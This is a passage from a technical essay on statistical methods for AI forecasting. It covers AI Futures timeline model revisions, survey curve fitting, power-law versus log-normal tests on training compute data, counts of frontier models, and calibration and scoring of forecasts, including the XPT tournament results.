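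#### From 2027 to 2029

In May 2025, Lifland revised the time-horizon method, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the 80% interval moved from October 2025–2039 to April 2026–2052. Most of the 18-month shift in the median came from better modelling of diminishing returns in software research, a structural change that added 13 months by itself. Making accelerating doublings less likely at first and more likely later added 5 months. Two other changes only widened distributions. Adding uncertainty about software's share of progress added 3 months, and replacing the fixed 10% shrinkage with a distribution added 1 month.

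The other method adds up the gaps between saturating RE-Bench and a superhuman coder, and its forecast moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The probability it gives to early dates depends partly on the correlation between gaps. If the six log-normal gaps were perfectly correlated, their total would have a 10% chance of being under 4.3 months. If they were independent, the chance would be under 4%, because every gap would have to be shorter than 4.3 months. The correlation of 0.7 therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely than independence would.

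A programming error also made these dates too early. In the model, AI gradually speeds up research as it crosses the gaps. If research starts at 1.1 times normal pace and ends at 8.5 times, the pace halfway should have been 1.87 times normal, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error moved the median by about nine months, half the shift from all the May revisions to the time-horizon method combined.

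### Doubling times as short as two weeks

The gaps method has a separate doubling time for the period after AI saturates RE-Bench, with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 18 months. One objection is that this interval implies an implausible process. If we model a doubling as a random walk that has to cover a distance of ln 2, the time it takes follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. Matching the mean and variance of that distribution to those of the method's log-normal gives the drift and noise of the walk.

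| | Doubling time in 2025 | After RE-Bench saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval of the log-normal | 2.5 to 9 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
| Mean, m | 5.4 months | 8.0 months |
| Shape, λ | 18.9 months | 1.3 months |
| Drift, μ, per year | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Noise, K, over a year | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Chance that the time horizon shrinks in a year | 0.3% | 31% |

The 2025 interval corresponds to a sensible process. In the process for the later interval, the noise over a year is twice the drift. The average level grows at μ + K²/2 a year, and about two-thirds of that growth comes from the noise. Fast arrival would then depend mainly on lucky jumps and little on the underlying trend.

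But switching to the inverse Gaussian wouldn't fix this, because the matched curve's 10% and 90% quantiles are 0.44 and 18.7 months, almost the same as the log-normal's. Lifland's distribution also describes uncertainty about a steady doubling time, so he can hold it without believing that time horizons shrink in three years out of ten.

The objection applies more strongly to the interval than to the distribution family. At the interval's lower end, each doubling takes half a month, so the roughly five doublings that Lifland's median inputs leave at that stage would take two and a half months. Lifland and Jurkovic's reasons for going so low are that the trend may speed up, that RE-Bench differs from METR's other tasks and that extrapolation may overshoot the milestone. They combined these adjustments by intuition. The fastest measured trend they cite has a doubling time of 2.5 months, five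 times the interval's lower end.

### The AI Futures models

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods with one simulation. Each run draws values for the uncertain inputs, calculates a path for AI progress and records when that path reaches each milestone, instead of adding up log-normal gaps. The model links time horizons to effective compute rather than the calendar, so a slowdown in investment, chip production or hiring delays the milestones.

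The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and says that these changes moved its views more than new evidence did.

Lifland still widened the model's output by hand. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, and by December he thought that adjusted date looked better than the model's. His final 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. Measured from the start of 2026, the median wait is 4.3 times the 10% wait, and the 90% wait is 9.1 times the median. These ratios would be equal in a log-normal starting then, so his distribution has a longer upper tail.

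The 2026 version uses a weighted mix of three ways to set the threshold, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and thought that full automation of coding corresponds to about 20. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, it goes from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold to 40 would add only five months. A time-horizon threshold is much harder to set, since it is unclear whether any finite value corresponds to full automation.

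The 2026 forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. They leave out delays from regulation or a voluntary pause, so a forecast of the actual date needs a longer upper tail.

### Curves fitted to survey answers

Survey researchers face the reverse problem, because they ask for a few points and must fill in the rest of each person's distribution. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities year by year, which is essentially the method of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The aggregate gives a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than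 human workers.

Like other two-parameter families, the gamma usually can't match all three points. In one example from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This happens partly because the curve is fitted by squared differences in probability, so the gap between 90% and 99.98% counts as a modest error. Adamczewski estimates that this approach produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses, and notes that nobody had justified the choice of the gamma.

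Yet the family hardly changes the aggregate. Adamczewski tried Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, as well as flexible curves that pass through all three points, and found little difference. The gamma may also suit typical answers better than its critics suggest. The median answers about tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma with shape 1.5 and a median of 20 years has the other two quantiles at 4.9 and 53 years, whereas a log-normal through the first two answers would put the third at 80. (These are medians of separate answers, so they need not describe any real respondent.)

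How researchers combine the curves matters more. Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work because a few huge answers dominate, and the mean answer for a 90% chance was 457,000 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took the median of the fitted parameters. Adamczewski takes the median probability in each year, though with very low confidence that this improves on the mean.

| Aggregate in Adamczewski's analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
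|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These aggregates imply hazards (the yearly chance of arrival, given none so far) that move in opposite directions. For the averaged answers about tasks, the hazard is about 2.8% a year until 2031, 2.9% until 2047 and 1.4% until 2110. It falls after 2047 because most of the remaining probability comes from people who expected a long wait. For the combined median, the hazard rises from 0.9% a year to 1.9% and then 3.0% over the same three periods. A falling hazard in an averaged survey can therefore reflect disagreement between respondents, even if each of them expects the hazard to rise.

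The wording of the question has an even larger effect than the curve. Grace and colleagues found a median wait of 17 years for tasks when they asked for the year that matched a given probability, and 34 years when they asked for the probability by a given year. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved their combined median from 2047 to 2116, although automating every task would seem to automate every occupation too.

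## Testing a distribution against a sample: training compute across AI models

Researchers have estimated training compute for several hundred released AI models, so we can test a distribution for training compute against a sample, which we can't do for a belief about an arrival date. We can use these estimates to rule out some distributions, but often not to choose between the rest. The models missing from the sample can matter more than the choice of distribution family.

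### Preparing the data

The first step is to remove the time trend. At 4.5-fold growth a year, typical training compute rose by 4.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) over the seven years from 2017 to 2023. If releases were spread evenly over that period, growth alone would give the pooled sample a log-spread of 1.3 OOM. To remove the trend, a researcher takes base-10 logarithms of compute, fits a straight line against release date and keeps the residuals, which are the models' distances above or below the line. If the spread differs between years, the pooled residuals will look heavy-tailed even when each year is log-normal, so plotting each year separately also helps.

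The next step is a quantile plot, which shows the i-th smallest of the n residuals against the (i − ½)/n quantile of the standard normal distribution. If compute is log-normal around the trend, the points lie close to a straight line whose slope is the log-spread. Heavy tails bend the points upwards at the right end and downwards at the left. If budgets cap compute, the points level off at the right.

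A formal test can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and the fitted curve. Standard tables of thresholds for rejecting a curve assume that the researcher chose it before seeing the data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that these tables are wrong when the parameters are estimated from the same sample, because fitting pulls the curve towards the data. For 296 values, the standard threshold at the 5% level is 0.078, but it falls to 0.052 when the mean and standard deviation are fitted to the sample. A researcher using the standard table would therefore accept a log-normal with a distance of 0.065, even though this exceeds the correct threshold.

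The researcher can find the p-value by simulation, without tables. They draw 296 values from the fitted curve, refit the parameters to them (including the time trend), record the KS distance and repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated distances that exceed the distance for the real data.

Finally, the researcher fits each family by finding the parameters that maximise the sum of the log densities, then compares the families' maximum log-likelihoods. All the densities must be per unit of the same scale, either FLOP or log FLOP. With 296 values, an extra parameter must raise the maximum log-likelihood by at least 2.8 to improve the Bayesian information criterion.

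### Why a straight line proves little

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so people often plot the data that way, see a line and conclude that they have a power law. But a log-normal can look almost as straight. With σ in natural-log units, the slope of its density on such a plot is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

For a log-spread of 1.5 OOM, the slope changes only from −1.19 to −1.58 between 10 times and 1,000 times the median. Random scatter in a small sample easily hides such a slight bend. A high r² (the share of variance that the line accounts for) isn't good evidence of a power law, because many other distributions also produce one.

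Fitting the line by regression can also give a badly wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with a tail exponent α of 1.5 (2.5 in their paper, which uses the exponent of the density). Regression on a histogram gave 0.39 with a standard error of 0.05, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. The true distribution has a finite mean, but a researcher who trusted the regression would conclude that the mean is infinite.

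### The Clauset method

Clauset and colleagues combine four steps, which use only the upper tail because few quantities follow a power law throughout their range.

1. **Choose where the tail starts.** Try each possible starting point x_min, fit a power law to the values above it and measure the KS distance. Keep the x_min with the smallest distance. A starting point that is too low includes data that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high wastes data.
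2. **Fit the exponent.** In a power-law tail, ln(x/x_min) has an exponential distribution with rate α, so the estimate is one over its average, α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min). Its standard error is about α̂/√n.
3. **Simulate for a p-value.** Build artificial samples that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resample the real data below it. Repeat the first two steps on each one. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real sample, reject the power law. About 2,500 simulations give the p-value to two decimal places.
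4. **Compare with the log-normal.** Fit a log-normal to the same tail, subtract its log density from the power law's at each point and add up the differences to get R. Divide R by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The sign shows which family fits better, and a result near zero means that the data can't tell.

The third step matters because the fourth only ranks the two families, and the better one may still fit badly.

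We can apply most of this to a list from Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP, 25 of which have numerical estimates. With x_min fixed at 10^25, the logarithms add up to 26.0, so α̂ is 25/26.0 = 0.96, with a standard error of 0.19. This estimate isn't precise enough to show whether α is above 1, and so whether the mean is finite.

The KS distance is 0.15. When samples of 25 are drawn from a true power law and each is refitted, about one in ten has a KS distance above 0.19, so the test doesn't reject the power law. A log-normal fits the same 25 values very slightly better, with R = −0.43. Dividing R by s√n gives −0.5, for a p-value of about 0.6, so neither family fits significantly better than the other.

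The two curves still differ for larger models. Of models above 10^25 FLOP, the power law puts 1.2% above 10^27 and the log-normal puts 0.25% there. Above 10^28, the figures are 0.13% and 0.002%.

This example also skips the first step of the preparation, because it pools models from 2023 to 2025. If compute were log-uniform in each year, up to a ceiling that rose every year, low values would appear in all three years but the highest only in 2025. The pooled sample would then thin out towards the top, much as a power law does.

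#### How many values a tail test needs

Clauset and colleagues simulated samples from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. With 100 or fewer values, their test on average did not reject the power law for any of the three. The table shows roughly how many values the fourth step needs to tell a log-normal from a power law. It assumes that the data are log-normal and that the test should have a 50% chance of giving a p-value below 0.1. The number of values needed doesn't depend on the log-spread.

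| Where the tail starts | Values needed in the tail | Values needed in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| At the median | 80 | 160 |
| One log-spread above the median | 270 | 1,700 |
| Two log-spreads above the median | 820 | 36,000 |

A sample of 296 models has only about 47 values more than one log-spread above the median, far fewer than the 270 needed.

Even in larger samples, it is often unclear whether a power law or a log-normal fits better. Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 datasets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, from city populations to deaths in wars. The power law passed the third step in 17 of them. But the log-normal fit clearly worse than the power law in only one dataset, the sizes of files downloaded from the web, and there the power law had failed the third step. In such cases they recommend looking for a theoretical reason to prefer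 one family. That reason needs to be quite specific, because small changes to a random growth process can produce either distribution.

### Dividing up compute instead of fitting a family

Kumar and Manning found no family that clearly suited the 296 notable models they took from Epoch AI's database, so they modelled how developers divide each year's training compute. Let m be a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run. They found that the share of compute spent on models of size m or less is close to

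A(m) = m^k

with k between about 0.9 and 1.1 in the years they studied.

This formula also determines how many models there are of each size. If developers spend C on training in total, models between m and m + dm account for C × k × m^(k−1) × dm of it. If the largest run takes a share s of the total, a model of size m uses m × s × C. Dividing the first by the second gives

number of models = (k/s) × m^(k−2) × dm

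Multiplying the density by m × ln 10 gives the number of models per OOM, (2.3k/s) × m^(k−1). When k = 1, m drops out and every OOM below the largest has 2.3/s models, which is a log-uniform distribution. With k = 0.9, each OOM has 1.26 times as many models as the one above it, and with k = 1.1 it has 0.79 times as many.

The table applies this to 2023, when the largest run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the total. The last column divides the compute in each band by the average size of a model there, assuming a log-uniform spread. (The shares are calculated from Kumar and Manning's FLOP figures. The three smallest percentages in their own table are too low by a factor of 100, apparently because they are fractions with a percent sign added.)

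| Model size, in FLOP | Compute spent, in FLOP | Share of total | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 1.22 × 10^26 | 90% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 | 8.6% | 6 |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.36 × 10^24 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 1.43 × 10^23 | 0.11% | 7 |
| 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 1.51 × 10^22 | 0.011% | 8 |

The Clauset method can't fit this distribution without modification, because its formula for α̂ assumes a distribution with a positive tail exponent and no upper limit. Here the tail exponent is 1 − k, which is about zero.

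#### Does k near 1 show a log-uniform distribution?

Kumar and Manning estimate k by fitting a straight line on two logarithmic axes, so the doubts about such lines apply here too. The total compute in a band is the number of models times the average compute per model. Compute per model changes tenfold with each order of magnitude, which outweighs any moderate change in the number of models.

Suppose the training compute of a year's models is log-normally distributed with a log-spread of 1.5 OOM, and the largest model is 3 OOM above the median. The third OOM below the largest model then contains 3.6 times as many models as the first, whereas a log-uniform distribution would have equal numbers in both. But a line fitted to the compute shares at each of the six OOMs below the largest model still has k = 0.97 and accounts for about 95% of the variance.

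Counting models is a more direct test. Kumar and Manning report how many models came within half an OOM, one OOM and one and a half OOMs of the frontier each year. Subtracting successive counts gives the number in each half-OOM band.

| Year | Nearest half OOM | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 2022 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2023 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are nearly equal in 2020 and 2023, but the second band has the most models in 2021 and 2022. Across all years, the bands contain 17, 36 and 24 models. If the bands were equally likely, totals at least this uneven would arise about 3% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence against equal likelihood, because developers often release several sizes of one model together. Equal numbers per OOM look like a reasonable approximation close to the frontier, but these counts don't cover models more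 than 1.5 OOM below it.

### Models missing from the sample

At lower levels of compute, the database leaves out many models. To qualify as notable, a model must have over 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or clear historical importance. Models near the frontier usually meet at least one of these conditions, but small models often meet none. Recent small models are especially likely to be missing because citations take years to build up, which is why Kumar and Manning left out 2024.

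Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A database count of models with compute estimates could therefore be about four times too low at this threshold, which is two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

A gap like this changes the apparent shape of the distribution. If the share of models that the database captures falls steadily to a quarter at 2.5 OOM below the frontier, it falls by a factor of 1.74 per OOM. An observed k of 1 then corresponds to a true k of about 0.76. Each OOM actually has 1.74 times as many models as the one above it, so the true distribution isn't log-uniform.

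Secrecy also removes some of the largest models from the sample. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of the largest known models have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a quantile plot would omit about a quarter of them. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. In its test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size barely affect the overall spread.

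### From the distribution to a count

To forecast how many models will pass a threshold, Kumar and Manning first project total compute for AI. They give three-quarters of the weight to a forecast of 3.4-fold growth a year and a quarter to the historical rate of 6.3-fold, for an average of 4.1. They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then draw the largest run's share of training compute, s, at random and add models to each size band until the band's compute is used up.

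For k = 1, adding up all the models above a threshold T in one year gives

(1/s) × ln(sC/T)

Starting from 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute in 2023, with s = 0.158, this formula gives 23, 32, 39 and 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2028. The medians from Kumar and Manning's full simulation rise by 22, 32, 40 and 48 in those years.

A smaller s gives more models because the same compute is divided among more large runs. Historical values of s range from 15% in 2022 to 46% in 2020, excluding an outlier of 78% in 2018. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models near the frontier, so they project s using a log-normal distribution between 5% and 50%. Its median is 15.8%, compared with 27.5% for a uniform distribution over the same range. Using the log-normal instead of the uniform raises the median projected number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end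 of 2028 from 137 to 165.

The uniform distribution also includes small shares, which produce very high counts, and this keeps the difference from being larger. Fixing s at 27.5% every year would give only about 112 models.

Other assumptions matter more. The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2028 with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Median above 10^25 FLOP | 90% interval | Median above 10^27 FLOP |
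|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 103–306 | 27 |
| Uniform distribution for s | 137 | 88–287 | 26 |
| Equal weight on both growth rates | 195 | 115–363 | 41 |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 132–380 | 40 |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | 205–637 | 26 |

The last row shows one way to allow for missing small models. It more than doubles the count above 10^25 FLOP, which will be several OOMs below the frontier by 2028, but barely changes the count above 10^27. My calculation suggested a milder correction, with k at 0.76, which gives around 260 models above 10^25 FLOP. The 90% interval in the first row includes 260, but Kumar and Manning designed it to reflect uncertainty about their inputs, not about missing models.

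Epoch AI also avoids choosing a family of distributions. It takes the residuals from the historical trend between 2010 and 2024, scales them so that the largest run equals 1, and draws future models from their histogram. This keeps the shape of the data, including the gaps left by missing models. The shape varies a lot from year to year, and using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

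The two forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are close for the start of 2027 but diverge by the start of 2028. Epoch AI's median rises from about 30 to 80 between those dates, while Kumar and Manning's rises from 24 to 47. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the start of 2028, 27 to 81, barely includes Epoch AI's median.

So far, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast, which had medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count of 33 models runs to about mid-2025, roughly halfway between those dates. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, so the true count for that date could be as high as 55, not counting any undisclosed models.

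## Testing a distribution against outcomes: calibration and scoring

An outcome inside a 90% interval is weak evidence that the forecast was good, because any wider interval that included this one would have contained the outcome too. Good forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and they are also as narrow as the evidence allows. Forecasters can check calibration by counting how often outcomes fall inside their intervals, but they need a score to reward narrowness as well.

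### Coverage and the position of each outcome

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Taking logarithms never moves an outcome into or out of an interval, so coverage is the same on a linear or a log scale. A forecaster with no knowledge can achieve 90% coverage by giving an interval from zero to infinity nine times out of ten and one that is almost certain to miss the tenth time.

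The probability integral transform uses more of the forecast. It replaces each outcome y with

u = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values of y or less. An outcome at the forecast's median has u = 0.5, and one at its 95% quantile has u = 0.95. If the forecasts are calibrated, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a histogram of many outcomes is roughly flat. Values piled up near both 0 and 1 mean that the distributions were too narrow, and values piled up in the middle mean that they were too wide. If most values are above 0.5, the forecasts were too low.

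Because u has no units, a forecaster can pool outcomes for costs, compute and time horizons in one histogram. Farmer and Lafond did much the same in their hindcasts when they divided each error by its expected size.

### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score, or log score, is ln f(x), the natural logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the outcome x. Higher scores are better.

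Density depends on the scale, but differences in log score don't. If g is the density per order of magnitude (OOM), then

ln f(x) = ln g(log10 x) − ln(x ln 10)

The last term depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for every forecaster and cancels when we subtract one score from another. Anyone who uses the log score therefore doesn't have to choose a scale, as *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) points out.

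The disadvantage of the logarithmic score is that one bad miss can outweigh many good forecasts. With a log-normal forecast, an outcome four standard deviations from the median on the log scale scores 8 points below one at the median. Sixteen outcomes that are each one standard deviation away lose the same total. A forecast scores minus infinity if it gave the outcome zero density, as a log-uniform forecast does for any outcome outside its bounds. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes an influenza forecasting contest that avoided infinite penalties by cutting scores off at −10, and notes that the cut-off score was no longer proper.

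### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast's probability was from the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

Here 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise, which is the cumulative curve of a perfect forecast. The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and this perfect one, so lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

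The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in the same units as the quantity, so the choice of scale matters. When a log-normal forecast matches the true distribution, its average raw CRPS is proportional to the median for a given log-spread σ. A quantity with the same σ but a median a hundred times larger therefore counts a hundred times as much in an overall average. If the forecaster takes logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring, the average is σ/√π, regardless of the median.

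#### Two forecasters, two models

Suppose forecasters A and B predict the time horizons of a small model and a frontier model. All their forecasts are log-normal with a log-spread of 0.30 OOM, so about two-thirds of the probability is within a factor of two of the median. The small model's horizon turns out to be 2 hours and the frontier model's 200 hours. A's median is correct for the small model and double the true value for the frontier model. B's median is a quarter of the true value for the small model and correct for the frontier model.

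| Forecast | Median | Log score, per natural-log unit | Log score, per hour | CRPS, natural logs | CRPS, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small model | 2 h | −0.55 | −1.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| A, frontier model | 400 h | −1.05 | −6.35 | 0.42 | 135 |
| B, small model | 0.5 h | −2.55 | −3.25 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| B, frontier model | 200 h | −0.55 | −5.85 | 0.16 | 35 |
| A, total | | −1.60 | −7.60 | 0.58 | 135 |
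| B, total | | −3.10 | −9.10 | 1.17 | 36 |

A's total log score is 1.5 points higher than B's on both scales. A also has the better log-scale CRPS, since its errors are smaller as factors. B's raw CRPS is almost four times better than A's because the small model contributes hardly anything to either total. B would have scored better on raw CRPS even if its forecast for the small model had been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

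Raw scores also penalize forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. If A's median for the frontier model had been 100 hours, half the outcome instead of double, its raw CRPS would have been 58 hours rather than 135. Bosse and colleagues show that, under exponential growth, if one forecaster underestimates the growth rate by ε and another overestimates it by ε, the low forecast's absolute error after time t is e^(−εt) times the high one's. AI progress has often been faster than expected, so raw scores put a lighter penalty on a common error, underestimating progress.

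Heavy tails are another reason to take logarithms. With a 90% interval of ×/÷ 100, the log-Laplace, log-Student-t and log-Cauchy all have an infinite CRPS on the raw scale, whatever the outcome, because the integral over the upper tail diverges. On the log scale, all three scores are finite.

#### Evidence from COVID-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues scored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations on both the raw and log scales. On the raw scale, scores rose and fell with the size of the epidemic, and the largest penalties were for predicting further growth after a peak. On the log scale, penalties were larger for missing the start of a wave, when numbers were low. The models' ranking on a single forecast was usually similar on both scales, but rankings based on average scores over many forecasts changed considerably.

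On the log scale, scores for predicted medians of 10 and 100,000 cases still differed by a factor of about two. With square roots instead of logarithms, they differed by a factor of more than ten.

Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of computing the CRPS from the logarithms of the forecast and outcome, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this mistake favoured overconfident models.

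Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logs. This makes little difference to counts above about 5, but adding 10 instead can change the ranking. The choice of constant would matter for a forecast of how many AI models exceed a threshold that few have reached.

### What twenty forecasts can show

A calibrated forecaster who gives twenty independent 90% intervals will have two misses on average, no misses 12% of the time, and five or more 4% of the time. Five misses are therefore reasonable grounds for suspecting miscalibration, but four are not.

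The test often fails to detect overconfidence. If the log-spreads are all 22% too small, the true coverage is 80%, and the forecaster has a 37% chance of missing five or more. Detecting that error four times out of five would take about 70 independent intervals.

A histogram of u doesn't solve the problem. With twenty outcomes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the observed values of u and a flat distribution must exceed 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. If every median is too low by half a log-spread, the true distance is only 0.20. The 0.29 threshold comes from the standard table, which is valid here because nobody fitted the forecasts to the outcomes.

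Forecasts in AI are rarely independent, since many depend on the same trend. If n errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9. The same correlation raises the chance of five or more misses from 4% to about 13%, and the chance of a perfect record from 12% to about a third. Both very good and very bad records become more common, even though the forecaster is no better or worse. Cotra's low estimate of growth in effective compute, for example, made all her early probabilities too low together, and it would be wrong to count each year as a separate failure.

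Distinguishing between tails takes more data still. Suppose an outcome counts as extreme if it falls at least twice as far from the median, on a log scale, as the end of the 90% interval. The probability of an extreme outcome is 0.1% under a log-normal and 1.8% under a log-Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The chance of at least one in twenty independent forecasts is then 2% under the log-normal and 31% under the log-Student-t. Seeing none is therefore only weak evidence for the log-normal, and rejecting the log-Student-t at the 5% level would take about 160 independent forecasts with no extreme outcome. A single extreme outcome is much more informative, though it may mean that the median was wrong rather than the tail.

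### Predicting counts of AI models for past years

To test their forecast of how many models exceed compute thresholds, Kumar and Manning applied their method to past years, a test they call retrodiction. All 24 counts they checked fell inside the model's 90% intervals.

Calibrated intervals should have missed about 2.4 of the counts, and would have had an 8% chance of missing none if the counts were independent. But a perfect record is unsurprising even for intervals of the right width. Several of the counts were zeros for thresholds that no model had come near, and almost any method would have got those right. The rest overlap, because every model above 10^24 FLOP is also above 10^23, and all the counts for a year depend on the same total compute.

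The larger problem is that Kumar and Manning set the model's inputs using the same years. For example, their lowest value for the largest run's share of training compute, 15%, is from 2022. A forecaster working at the end of 2021 wouldn't have had that figure, would probably have assumed a higher share, and so would have predicted too few models for 2022. Assuming 30% would have cut the prediction by about half.

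A stricter test would fit the model to the years up to 2020, forecast 2021, then add a year and repeat. This would produce only a handful of forecasts, but each would be made under the uncertainty a real forecaster faces. The counts since 2023 are a fairer test for the same reason, and so far they agree with the forecast, but they amount to little more than one observation of one trend.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

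In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity and related trends. They could revise their answers until 31 October. Some questions were about the inputs to forecasts of transformative AI.

One question in the XPT forecasting tournament was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as $35 million, with a 90% interval from $10 million to $70 million. Each end of the interval is the median of individual forecasts for that quantile. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the experts' median as $60 million and cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million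 to train by August 2022. If this is right, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was too low before the tournament closed. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-4, so part of their error was in estimating how much had already been spent.

The forecasting website Metaculus later resolved its own question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, at $178 million. If that figure also holds for the tournament's question, the outcome was 2.5 times the top of the superforecasters' interval.

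They also expected costs to grow slowly. Hadshar infers from their medians for 2024 and 2050 that spending would double every 8.4 years, from $35 million to about $300 million. The Metaculus figure is already more than half of that. Their 90% range for growth in spending, 6.4% to 11% a year, lay entirely below the range of 34% to 91% that Epoch AI derived from past data. Their range was too narrow as well as centered too low, since one that allowed for past growth to continue would have reached much higher.

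Hardware prices gave a similar result. The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for that year was already above the interval, so the median was too low by more than a factor of two. This comparison calls for some caution because the tournament asked about retail prices and large companies pay less.

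#### Errors as factors

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table combines two technology results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* with the training costs above.

| Quantity in 2024 | Group | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | Superforecasters | 0.32 | 0.01 | 32 times too high |
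| | Experts | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 times too high |
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | Superforecasters | $4.50 | $7.50 | 1.7 times too low |
| | Experts | $3.50 | $7.50 | 2.1 times too low |
| Most expensive AI training run | Superforecasters | $35 million | $178 million (Metaculus) | 5 times too low |
| | Experts | $60 million | $178 million (Metaculus) | 3 times too low |

The superforecasters' errors were 0.31 million tonnes for carbon capture, $3 for hydrogen and $143 million for AI spending, which are not usefully comparable. Expressed as ratios between forecast and outcome, the carbon capture error is the largest and the hydrogen error the smallest. The forecasters overestimated carbon capture and underestimated AI spending, so general pessimism about technology can't explain the results.

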